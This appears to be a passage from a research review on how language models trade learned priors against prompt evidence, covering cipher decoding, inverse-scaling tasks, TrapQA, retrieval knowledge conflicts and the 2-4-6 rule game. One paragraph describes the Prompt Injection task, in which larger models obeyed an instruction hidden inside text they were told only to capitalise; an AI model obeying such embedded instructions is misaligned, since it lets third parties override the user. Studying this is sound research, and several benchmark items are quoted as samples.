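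The model's expectations influenced its answers more when it was less able to do the task. GPT-4's answers in rot-13 differed from the correct text by 3.4 characters on average, but in the much rarer cipher rot-10 they differed by 68.4. In many of the rot-10 answers, GPT-4 wrote well-known lines that had almost nothing to do with the message, such as "To be or not to be" and a version of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog".

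*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) similarly reports that deliberately damaged models favoured frequent default answers. On questions about capital cities, the popularity of the place in the question had no effect after controlling for the frequency of the answer. This agrees with McCoy and colleagues' finding that the output matters more than the input.

A model that can barely decode a message, like GPT-4 with rot-10, should rely more on its prior, so favoring familiar text does not by itself show that a model overweights its prior. Also, not every fluent error comes from general word frequency. In another cipher, GPT-4 changed "decision" to "decryption", a much rarer word, apparently because the instructions were about codes.

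The measured effect of word frequency can also depend on how researchers test a model. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) compares models' grammatical judgements about sentences with common and rare words. For one construction with "there" as the subject, accuracy was 2.6 points higher with the rarest words when researchers compared the probabilities of two sentences, but 12.4 points lower when they asked the models yes-or-no questions. A model may therefore still distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences containing rare words, even when it answers questions about them badly.

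One way to separate a model's prior from its skill is to remove the evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asked which of the 26 possible shift ciphers had produced them. Random letters do not favour any shift, but each model consistently preferred some, and these differed between models. Part of this preference may be for particular numbers rather than particular ciphers. Still, researchers could use the measured prior as a baseline, then add real evidence and check whether the model changes its answers enough.

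### Output rates and corpus rates

A model that only copied the statistics of its training text would produce each pattern about as often as it appears in similar contexts in that text. If a model produces a common pattern more often than that, copying alone can't explain the difference. Testing this requires a model whose training text is public.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared gender bias in the output of the base model OLMo 7B with gender bias in its training collection, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they searched up to 100,000 documents for male or female words, such as "he" and "she", in the same sentence as the occupation. They then had the model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber" and counted the gendered words in its output. The average distance from an even split was 0.25 in the training text, equivalent to 75%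 for one gender and 25% for the other, and 0.35 in the output, equivalent to 85% and 15%.

The output shifted mainly towards men relative to the corpus. Women's share was 16 points lower in farming, fishing and forestry, and about 6 points lower in personal care, where the corpus leaned towards women. A model that exaggerated each occupation's majority would have raised women's share in personal care, so the result looks more like a general preference for male words.

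The counting method may account for part of the excess. Thaler and colleagues searched the corpus sentence by sentence but classified whole responses, and discarded every response that contained words for both genders. If each response had two gendered words, each independently male with a probability of 75%, about 56% of the responses would be all male and 6% all female. Discarding the mixed responses would then leave a split of 90% to 10%. The real distortion is smaller because words about the same person are not independent. The corpus rate also covers every kind of sentence about plumbers, and the rate in descriptions of a plumber's typical day may differ.

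Corpus counts can be too low. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that a widely used search index finds only exact matches, so it misses a sentence reprinted with different punctuation. If an index undercounts a phrase, a model that reproduces the phrase at its true rate in the corpus will seem to overproduce it.

Counts of exact phrases are also a poor guide to how a model treats text it has never seen. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) examined how Pythia models, which were also trained on the Pile, order two adjectives before a noun. The models chose the expected order for up to about 85% of pairs that had not yet appeared in their training. They must have learned a general pattern, so a phrase can have a high prior probability even if its count is zero.

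Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, read the models' probabilities directly, which avoided the complications of counting generated text. They used 600 word pairs in eight languages. Each pair, such as "men and women", is grammatical in either order. Six open models usually preferred the order that was more common in large web corpora, but the strength of the preference often differed from the corpus frequencies. The corpora were not the models' own training text, and the distance measures do not show whether the models' preferences were stronger or weaker than the corpus frequencies would predict.

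Even a clear excess need not come from pre-training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They called a model biased on a request if it gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. By this standard, Anthropic's Sonnet-5 was biased on 78% of the requests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 55%. The sampling temperature of 0.6 accounts for some of the repetition. At that setting, an answer with a probability of 50% and five alternatives at 10% each would appear about 75% of the time.

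Every model ran at the same temperature, though, so temperature can't explain the differences between versions of Olmo-3-7B, a later model in the OLMo series. The base model was biased on 18% of the requests, the version after instruction tuning on 36%, and the final version after reinforcement learning on 52%. Most of the increase came from answers that changed when Vo and colleagues put the same request into an everyday situation. Answers that stayed the same after the rewording were about as common in the base model (10% of requests) as in the final one (13%), and were more likely to match the base model's top answer. Pre-training therefore seems to account for many of this model's stable preferences, while post-training added most of the repetition that depends on the wording.

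## Prompts that contradict what the model has learned

The ciphers used by McCoy and colleagues often left a model uncertain about the message, and an uncertain model should favour familiar text. Other researchers write plain-language prompts that settle the answer, and choose cases where a learned pattern suggests a different one. Even a strong prior should then make almost no difference. If a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 for the familiar answer, and the prompt favours the other answer by a million to one, Bayes' rule gives the familiar answer odds of about 1 to 10,000.

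A model that gives the familiar answer when the prompt contradicts it may have overweighted its prior. But it may also have misread the prompt, treated an implausible claim in it as unreliable, or written what people usually write in that kind of text.

### Strong priors and unwanted imitation

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Larger models predict their training text better, so such a task may reveal something harmful that comes with better prediction. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that they received 99 submissions and awarded eleven prizes. They tested the tasks on models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, whose training computation varied by a factor of about 100,000. Paid workers agreed with the intended answers on at least 98% of the items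 they checked, so people, at least, could determine the answers from the prompts.

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by likely cause. The "strong prior" category covers tasks on which a model tends to repeat a memorised sequence instead of following the instructions in the prompt. The "unwanted imitation" category contains one task, on which models seem to copy a human mistake. These two categories roughly match the overweighted prior and dataset imitation. The remaining tasks contained either an easier question that a model could confuse with the real one, or misleading examples.

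Memo Trap is a strong-prior task. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and starts the quote with "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder", the proverb's usual ending. In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as size increased. GPT-4 and an early version of it trained with reinforcement learning both scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

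In Redefine, another task in this category, the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. For example, one prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π. The smallest model in every family did better than chance, and the largest did worse than the smallest.

The task for unwanted imitation used modus tollens, an argument of the form "if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false." In one prompt, the premises are that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The model must decide whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. It does, but people often get such arguments wrong, as Wason showed in 1968. In most model families, the small models scored near 100% and the large ones near 0%. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the larger models had learned the error from human writing.

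The correct answer to every item in this task was "Yes", so a model that simply preferred "No" would also score 0%. The workers who checked the items agreed with the intended answer 98.8% of the time, which makes human error a less obvious source of the models' errors. A third possibility is that a model ignores the odd premise and reasons that someone without a dog may well have a cat. Its knowledge about pets would then override the prompt, which would make this a strong-prior task.

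People almost always end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder", and few texts precede the proverb with an instruction to end it differently. A base model that chooses "fonder" despite such an instruction may therefore be imitating its training text well. The same choice is harder to excuse in a model trained to follow instructions, such as the version of GPT-4 that had undergone reinforcement learning. McKenzie and colleagues also note that a model might be starting a longer sentence that gives the famous ending and then departs from it.

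Another strong-prior task suggests that post-training can make the problem worse. In Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the mistake more often, and this tendency increased more steeply with size in two families that had received further training on human preferences or highly rated answers. These models may have learned that users usually want their typos fixed.

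The fourth strong-prior task, Prompt Injection, fits the category poorly. The prompt tells the model to capitalise some sentences and ignore any instructions in them, but large models tended to follow an instruction contained in one of the sentences. McKenzie and colleagues connect this with a better ability to follow instructions, which is a learned habit but not an expectation about a particular fact or phrase.

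Some of the downward trends reversed in a larger model. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used almost five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. At that size, accuracy recovered on six tasks, including Memo Trap, Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, but kept falling on Redefine. Even with the recovery, the largest PaLM model still scored below chance on Memo Trap.

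Wei and colleagues then added one solved example to each prompt. On Redefine, this stopped performance from declining with model size, and the largest model improved. When the solved example also included written reasoning, PaLM models of every size got almost every Modus Tollens item right. The models could therefore draw the correct conclusion, but did not do so with the original prompt. Unlike an ideal reasoner, a model may need an example to recognise that it should take literally a statement as strange as π now meaning 462.

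### Longer reasoning on the same tasks

A model can also use more computation by reasoning for longer before it answers. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested whether this has the same effect as making a model larger in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They ran nine of the prize tasks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with different limits on reasoning length. The table compares their results on four tasks with those for PaLM.

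| Task | Larger PaLM models, without examples | Longer reasoning in the 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Accuracy falls, then partly recovers | o3 and o4-mini improve, Claude Sonnet 4 gets worse once it reasons |
| Redefine | Accuracy falls | Claude Sonnet 4 improves, the others stay about the same |
| Resisting Correction | Accuracy falls, then partly recovers | All three improve |
| Modus Tollens | Accuracy falls, then partly recovers | All three stay above 98% |

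Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on Memo Trap dropped when the researchers switched reasoning on, but longer reasoning did not lower it further. Otherwise, reasoning generally helped or made little difference. The prize tasks had been public for about two years by then, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Gema and colleagues also tested whether models apply a memorised solution when a question merely resembles a known problem. They wrote new questions that look like famous puzzles but have trivial answers. The birthday paradox is that a group of only 23 people has a better-than-even chance of including two who share a birthday. One of the new questions mentions a room of n people and a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 were less accurate when they had larger reasoning budgets. In their written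 reasoning, they often named the paradox first and then applied its complicated solution.

When the researchers inserted irrelevant mathematical sentences into these paradox questions, accuracy tended to rise, most clearly for o3. The same kind of insertion lowered accuracy on similar questions that didn't resemble a famous paradox, as it should if it makes a question harder to read. Misreading alone would not easily explain this difference. Gema and colleagues suggest that the additions made the paradox harder to recognise, so the models relied on the question as written.

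This is better evidence than the prize tasks that a learned pattern can override a prompt, because the error became less common when the researchers weakened the resemblance. Still, people who write about a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday nearly always want to discuss the paradox, so that is a sensible prior for a model to have. The model errs by still relying on it when the question is about rooms.

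Longer reasoning can also lead a model away from a good prior. In another experiment, models predicted students' grades from data about their lives. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, which had a 0.73 correlation with the real grades. As it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were less useful, and its predictions got worse. When the prompt included other students' actual grades, the model used this evidence well and returned to hours of study.

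### Examples with their labels reversed

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* that larger models are better at setting aside what they have learned, the opposite of what the prize suggested the same year. They gave models prompts that contained labelled sentences, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and asked them to label a new one. They then swapped the labels, so that every favourable review in the prompt was marked "negative", but still scored answers by the labels' ordinary meanings. A model that followed the examples would therefore fall from high accuracy to nearly 0%, while the accuracy of a model that ignored them would not change.

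Small models' accuracy, measured against the original labels, hardly changed as the share of swapped labels in the examples rose from none to all. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the larger models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually followed the examples. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, which means they had stopped using the labels' ordinary meanings reliably but had not adopted the new ones.

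These prompts gave much stronger evidence than those in Redefine, with 16 examples for each label, or 32 in total. Suppose that labels normally match the content nine times in ten. Each swapped example is then nine times as probable if the labels have exchanged meanings, and 32 of them multiply the odds by 9³², or about 10³⁰, which is enough to outweigh any reasonable prior. A model might still suppose that the user had made mistakes and wanted the usual labels, since examples are not an explicit instruction. Still, the result helps to explain the conflict with the prize. Large models can have stronger expectations and also be better at learning from examples, so they may do badly with a single odd instruction and well with 32 consistent examples.

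Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no ordinary meaning for a review. Small models did much worse with these than with normal labels. They were evidently poor at learning any new rule from examples, so their failure with swapped labels does not show that a prior interfered.

Instruction tuning improved one of these abilities and weakened the other. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on tasks written as instructions, was better than PaLM at learning the meaning of "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 percentage points at the smallest size, but worse at adopting swapped labels. Measured against the original labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell clearly below 50%. A weaker ability to learn from the prompt can't explain this, because that ability had improved. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction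 tuning made the models rely more on the usual meanings of words. The prior in this experiment therefore came partly from post-training.

### A decisive fact about one of two scientists

Hu and colleagues built TrapQA, the most detailed recent test of this kind, to examine their latent key-task model. It checks whether a language model can have the facts it needs and still choose the wrong answer because of a familiar association.

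They began with 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, removed the names from their profiles, and searched for pairs with very similar careers. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both members of each pair, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. One description is of a theoretical physicist who gave a prestigious mathematics lecture and was a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choice is between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and Einstein is ruled out because he won the prize. After checks with ChatGPT and a final proofread, 2,925 questions remained.

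In the main version, the model saw only the two names and the description, and had no web access. In separate conversations, the researchers asked two control questions, called probes, about the decisive fact, which was whether each scientist had received the prize. In another version of the main question, the researchers supplied both scientists' profiles. The table shows the error rates for four models at two levels of reasoning.

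| Model | Reasoning | Names only | Names only, both probes correct | Profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 0.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 2.62% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 37.23% | 34.46% | 3.38% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.56% | 6.04% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.15% | 2.59% | 0% |
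| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 6.25% | 0% |

More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it had a role in writing the questions. Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

Some of the errors occurred because the model lacked the decisive fact. Error rates were much higher when a model had answered at least one probe incorrectly. However, depending on the model, 36% to 80% of errors came on questions where it had answered both probes correctly. Hu and colleagues conclude that these models had the relevant facts but did not apply them when comparing the two scientists.

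Each probe has only two possible answers, so some of the correct ones must have been lucky guesses. A model that knows one fact and guesses the other at random will get both probes right as often as it gets only one right. With low reasoning, Claude got exactly one probe right for 667 questions, and it got about 40% of the corresponding main questions wrong. Another 667 lucky cases with the same error rate would account for 266 of its 424 errors with both probes correct, leaving 158 that would need a different explanation. For Gemini with low reasoning, the same estimate removes only 16 of 57 errors, but for Claude with high reasoning, guessing could account for all 66. The estimate is rough because a wrong probe answer may reflect a mistaken belief rather than a guess. It suggests that models do sometimes fail to use facts they know, but less often than the raw figures imply.

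A profile may also be incomplete. If it omitted an award that a scientist really won, a model that knew about the award would be marked wrong when choosing from the names and right when choosing from the profiles. But that model's answer to the probe about the award would also be marked wrong, so faulty profiles cannot easily explain errors on questions where both probes were marked correct.

It is less clear that a learned association causes the remaining errors. Almost all of them disappeared when the models were given the profiles, even though the description and the tempting candidate were still present. If the models had been underweighting the decisive fact, more errors should have remained. The result is consistent with difficulty recalling and comparing two facts at once, which would also explain why reasoning helped some models so much. The decisive fact was often negative, so a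 model could also have failed by overlooking a word such as "never".

The frequency of the names alone does not seem to explain the errors. Hu and colleagues estimated each scientist's fame from the length of their Wikipedia page, its number of readers and its external links. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the others. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, for example, got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the others. Models have probably learned more about famous people, which makes those people easier to rule out. Hu and colleagues suggest that the associations that lead to errors are between people and specific attributes, such as awards or universities.

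One pattern does favour their account. When a model got just one probe wrong, it did worse if it missed the fact that excludes the wrong candidate than if it missed the fact about the right one. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2's error rates were 46% and 32%, respectively. We would expect this if the wrong candidate stays attractive until something rules it out, but it could also mean that the models work mainly by elimination.

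### The car wash and other everyday questions

In the second part of TrapQA, the prompt comes closer to determining the answer without recalled knowledge. Hu and colleagues introduce this part with the example of a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is so short, but the person should drive because the car has to be there to be washed. In the theory, "50 metres" is a frequent cue that calls up advice about short journeys, while "car wash" is the cue that matters.

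The car-wash question is an illustration and has no error rate of its own. The test has 500 similarly structured questions. In one, an inspector is waiting at a test pad to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk. In another, a payroll office scans receipts while a toll agency requires the original for a refund, and the user asks which version to give to payroll. The correct answer is a copy, so that the original can go to the agency.

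DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning got 36.4% of these questions wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.2%, GPT-5.2 got 8.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6%. On 211 of the questions, at least one of the four models failed. The models failed most often on questions where a machine had to be present for a test, and much less often on questions where a label had to stay attached to an object.

A missing biographical fact cannot cause these errors, but the answer does depend on an unstated practical requirement. The model has to infer, for example, that an inspector cannot check a trailer's brakes from a distance. It may fail to make that inference even if it has no habit of favouring the other answer. Some items also depend on how one imagines the scene. The right way to reach a projection operator during a live show is the show's chat, but a reader might think that someone could speak quietly to the operator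 in person.

Hu and colleagues chose tempting associations from a large collection of the first words people think of when they hear another word. This is a reasonable source of strong associations, but it does not measure how often the words occurred together in a model's training text. GPT then wrote the scenarios, and Claude and human reviewers checked them.

A useful comparison would be to put the car wash five kilometres away, so that the habit and the requirement both lead to the answer "drive". A model that answered correctly at five kilometres but incorrectly at 50 metres would be basing its answer on distance. It could still be imitating people, who usually do recommend walking when asked about a 50-metre journey. The experimenter would also have to check that the model knows why a car wash needs a car, as the probes did for the scientists.

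### Documents that contradict memory

Many assistants search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A knowledge conflict arises when such a document contradicts what the model learned in training. Early experiments on these conflicts seemed to give inconsistent results about whether models follow the document.

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct answers in real passages with other names. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, by Kortukov and colleagues, reproduces one of these altered passages, in which the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. Models in the 2021 experiment still gave the answer they had learned in training in up to 20% of cases on one set of questions and up to 75% on another set about news articles.

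Xie and colleagues suspected that passages made by substituting a name were too incoherent to be convincing, so they had a language model write complete false passages with supporting details. One names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and places the royal palace there. When a passage like this was the only document in the prompt, models were more likely to follow it than a passage with a substituted name. But when the prompt also contained a passage supporting the answer the model remembered, models often gave that answer.

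The two findings from Xie and colleagues are compatible, and an unbiased model could produce both. If a model starts at 9 to 1 in favour of its remembered answer and a coherent passage counts 20 to 1 against it, the model should follow the passage. If an equally strong passage supports the remembered answer, the two passages cancel out, the odds return to 9 to 1, and a Bayesian reasoner would keep the remembered answer. To show that a model overweights its prior, an experiment would have to find that it keeps the remembered answer even when the documents against it are clearly stronger than those for it.

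Distrust can also explain much of the resistance that Longpre and colleagues found. A passage that puts Mary Quant at the gates of heaven looks like a mistake or a joke, and a sensible reader asked about the real tradition would still answer "Saint Peter". That answer is wrong if the user asked only what the passage says. Unless the prompt makes clear which question the model should answer, researchers cannot count every remembered answer as an error.

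Kortukov and colleagues used genuine documents rather than false ones. They first asked models questions without any documents and kept the questions the models got wrong. After removing cases in which the wrong answer did not really contradict the document, they asked the remaining questions again with a passage that contained the correct answer. Across six question datasets, three open models repeated their original wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases.

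The models still made many mistakes. Llama 2 7B switched to the correct answer in 77% of cases on average, switched to a different wrong answer in about 21%, and kept its original answer in less than 2%. Misreading the passage therefore caused far more errors than repeating the memorized answer. The experiment used questions that the models had first answered incorrectly from memory, and they may have been less sure of those answers. Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, contradicted answers that the models had right. Weaker priors could explain part of the difference between the two studies.

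A smaller effect did look like confirmation bias. Models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared in the passage. One passage, for example, reports that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl halftime show, with Beyoncé as a guest. A model that had already guessed Beyoncé could keep that answer because her name is in the text. The presence of the wrong answer raised the chance of keeping it by roughly 1 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the collection.

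Kortukov and colleagues changed the passages to test whether models keep a remembered answer because it appears in the passage. When they masked the remembered answer, models kept it slightly less often, by at most 1.8 percentage points. But the share of correct answers did not generally rise, so many of these models presumably switched to another wrong answer. The effect was larger when they instead added the remembered answer after the passage, under the words "Unrelated text". On one collection, Llama 2 7B then kept its answer in 12% of cases, up from 0.4%.

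An error after the model's remembered answer is inserted into the prompt does not by itself show that memory caused the error. A model may copy a plausible name near the question whether or not it had given that name before. Inserting a wrong answer that the model had not given would provide a comparison. If the remembered answer had a larger effect, the model would be giving irrelevant text more weight because it agreed with its earlier answer.

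### Confidence and plausibility

Studying when a model trusts its memory requires cases where the document is right and cases where it is wrong. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the document by different amounts. A dose might become 1.2 times or ten times as large, and the name "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or the deliberately absurd "Blob Lawnface". The table covers the cases in which exactly one of the model's initial answer and the document was right.

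| Model | Followed a wrong document despite having been right | Kept a wrong answer despite a correct document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All six models abandoned correct memorized answers far more often than they kept incorrect ones. The low figures in the last column agree with those of Kortukov and colleagues. The prompts resembled the templates developers use for retrieval systems, so a model may have treated the document as the source it was supposed to use. In that case, a model that repeated a wrong document's claim was partly following instructions, and its answer does not show how probable it considered the claim.

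The models were less likely to follow a document when the altered answer was very different from the original or when their confidence in their initial answer was higher. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave its initial answer, for the models where that probability was available. For each increase of 10 percentage points in that probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

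Both tendencies are what Bayes' rule would produce. Suppose that a model gives a dose of 100 mg a probability of 60%, a dose of 120 mg a probability of 10%, and a dose of 1,000 mg a probability of 0.1%. It then reads a document that is 50 times as likely to state one of the other doses if that dose is correct than if 100 mg is correct. Compared with 100 mg, the odds are about 8 to 1 in favour of the document's dose if it is 120 mg, but 12 to 1 against it if it is 1,000 mg. The model therefore has good grounds to reject the second claim, even though the document is equally reliable in both cases. Resistance that increases with confidence is evidence of confirmation bias only if it increases faster than Bayes' rule allows.

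Wu and colleagues tested a simple correction, though they did not calculate how much models should resist a document. They had each model answer with and without the document, then used whichever answer had the higher probability. Accuracy improved in all three models, although the models also kept somewhat more of their own wrong answers. The size of the improvement depends on how many documents are wrong, which the researchers chose, but on this set of questions the models did better when their priors had more influence.

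## Experiments on seeking and accepting contrary evidence

In the experiments with misleading prompts and altered documents, the researchers chose the evidence a model saw. A model that has to find a software fault or test a scientific idea must choose its own evidence, and a one-sided choice can leave a wrong belief in place even if the model interprets every result correctly. Psychologists have long studied this choice with a simple number game, which also works with language models.

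### Wason's number game

Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2-4-6, told them that these fitted a rule, and asked them to find it. Participants proposed other triples and wrote down their reasons for each one, and the experimenter told them whether it fitted. They could announce a rule at any time, and a wrong announcement did not end the session. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many narrower rules also fit 2-4-6, so people who look only for confirmation will almost certainly get the rule wrong.

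A test is compatible if the proposed triple fits the player's current guess, and incompatible if it does not. A game might go like this:

| Current guess | Triple proposed | Type of test | Does it fit the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | 8-10-12 | Compatible | Yes |
| Even numbers rising by two | 20-22-24 | Compatible | Yes |
| Even numbers rising by two | 1-2-3 | Incompatible | Yes |
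| Numbers in increasing order | 6-4-2 | Incompatible | No |

The player could have kept testing triples like the first two without ever finding the guess wrong, because every triple that fits this guess also fits the rule. The third test is incompatible and refutes the guess. The fourth is also incompatible, but its result supports the new guess, so "compatible" and "incompatible" describe the player's choice of triple, not its result. With two tests of each type, the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests is 1.

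Six of the participants got the rule right on their first announcement. Their average ratio of incompatible to compatible tests was 1.79, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. In the end, 21 of the 29 participants found the rule.

### The game with language models

Jhaveri and colleagues replaced 2-4-6 with new triples and rules, so a model could not succeed by remembering Wason's answer. Each starting triple fits four of their rules, any of which could be the hidden one. For example, 97, 67 and 37 are all prime, are all positive, never increase, and include at least one prime. They tested 16 rules with five starting triples each, for a total of 80 games per model and prompt.

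In each round, the model guesses the hidden rule, proposes a triple, and is told whether the triple fits the rule. The game lasts 45 rounds, and the model succeeds if any of its guesses is correct. One language model judged whether the guesses were correct, and another turned each guess into a short program that checked whether the next triple fit that guess. One of the researchers checked samples of these judgements by hand and found that they were right at least 98.5% of the time.

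The paper counts three of its eight models twice, for a total of eleven, because they played both with and without a thinking mode. In thinking mode, a model writes a chain of thought before each move. The table gives the results with the ordinary instructions.

| Model | Success without thinking | Ratio without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
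| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 0.37 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | not tested | not tested | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | not tested | not tested | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 73% | 0.66 |

All the ratios are below 1, so every model made more compatible tests than incompatible ones. Across models and prompts, higher ratios were associated with more success. Thinking mode was an exception, since it raised the success of all three Qwen3 models but cut their ratios by more than half. Qwen3-32B made one incompatible test for every two compatible ones without thinking, and only one for every seven with it. Thinking must therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the models better at working out a rule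 from the answers they received.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates say little about the best models of late 2026.

### When compatible tests make sense

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is better understood as a general strategy of positive testing, or trying cases that fit one's guess. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a later psychology article, points out that players can solve Wason's game without trying to refute their guesses.

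How well positive testing works depends on how the guess relates to the rule. Suppose the guess and the rule each cover 1% of all triples, and half of the triples covered by the guess also fit the rule. A compatible test then has a 50% chance of getting a "no" and refuting the guess. A random incompatible test refutes the guess only if it fits the rule, which happens about 0.5% of the time. In Wason's game the advantage is reversed. Compatible tests of "even numbers rising by two" can never get a "no", while a random triple outside this guess is in increasing order, and so refutes the guess, about one time in six.

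Jhaveri and colleagues respond that their rules are generally broad, like Wason's. This is true of 13 of the 16 test rules, which each cover roughly an eighth or more of all triples in the range they use, −99 to 100. "At least one number is odd" covers seven eighths. But "all prime", "all cubes" and "all end with 1" each cover less than one triple in 500. If a model guesses "all positive" when the rule is "all prime", testing a triple that fits the guess, such as 10-8-4, immediately shows the mistake.

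The results for different kinds of rule suggest that positive testing hurt the models when the rule was broad. With the ordinary prompt, the six runs in thinking mode solved 48% to 92% of the games about number properties, a group that includes the three narrow rules, but only 0% to 40% of the games about whether the numbers were positive or negative. A model that starts from 97-67-37 and guesses "prime numbers" will never discover that the rule is "all positive" if it only tries primes. Breadth may not explain the whole difference, though, because rules about number properties may also be easier to think of.

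Klayman and Ha's objection also limits what we can infer about belief from the ratio, which reflects which triples a model tries but not whether it gives the results the right weight. A model could choose compatible tests every time and still drop its guess at the first "no". Such a model would search inefficiently but would not overweight its prior.

### Teaching models to test the opposite

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two changes to the instructions, both taken from research on people. In Think-in-Opposites, the model picks a feature of the example, imagines a triple with the opposite feature, and tests that triple. In Dual-Goal, the model looks for two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED. The MED rule is the opposite of the hidden rule, so a triple that gets a "no" is still an example of a rule the model is trying to describe.

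| Instructions | Average success with thinking (six runs) | Average success without thinking (five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 19% |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 13% |

The paper's main reported improvement, from 42% to 56%, averages the results of both new prompts and covers only runs with thinking. Without thinking, Dual-Goal made models less successful, and neither prompt significantly changed the ratio of tests. These models may not have been able to carry out a more complicated plan without first writing it down.

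Think-in-Opposites more or less tells the model to make incompatible tests, so a higher ratio partly shows that the model followed instructions. The gain in success rate is more informative, but it did not always depend on the ratio, since QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59% with Think-in-Opposites while its ratio stayed almost the same. Dual-Goal especially helped with the rules about positive and negative numbers, where the thinking models' success rates rose to between 53% and 93%.

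The researchers then trained models to behave this way without the special prompt. They recorded 72,000 test moves made under Think-in-Opposites, replaced the instructions with the ordinary ones, and trained a model to produce the same moves. This is a form of distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output or from its own output under a better prompt. When Qwen3-32B learned from its own moves, its success on new rules rose from 41% to 64% and its ratio from 0.14 to 0.33. Qwen3-8B improved most when it learned from the larger model's moves, which raised its success from 21% to 59%.

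The trained models also played a game that psychologists use with children, in which objects called blickets turn on a machine. The player has to find out which objects are blickets and whether, for example, one is enough or all have to be present. Qwen3-32B, trained only on the number game, improved from 57% to 77%. Qwen3-8B, trained on its own moves, gained two points, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance. Examples from 1,600 games can therefore change how a larger model tests hypotheses, even in a new setting, so the original preference is not a fixed limit of next-token prediction. However, the fact that further training can change the preference doesn't show which earlier stage of training produced it.

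### Does success just reflect a lucky prior?

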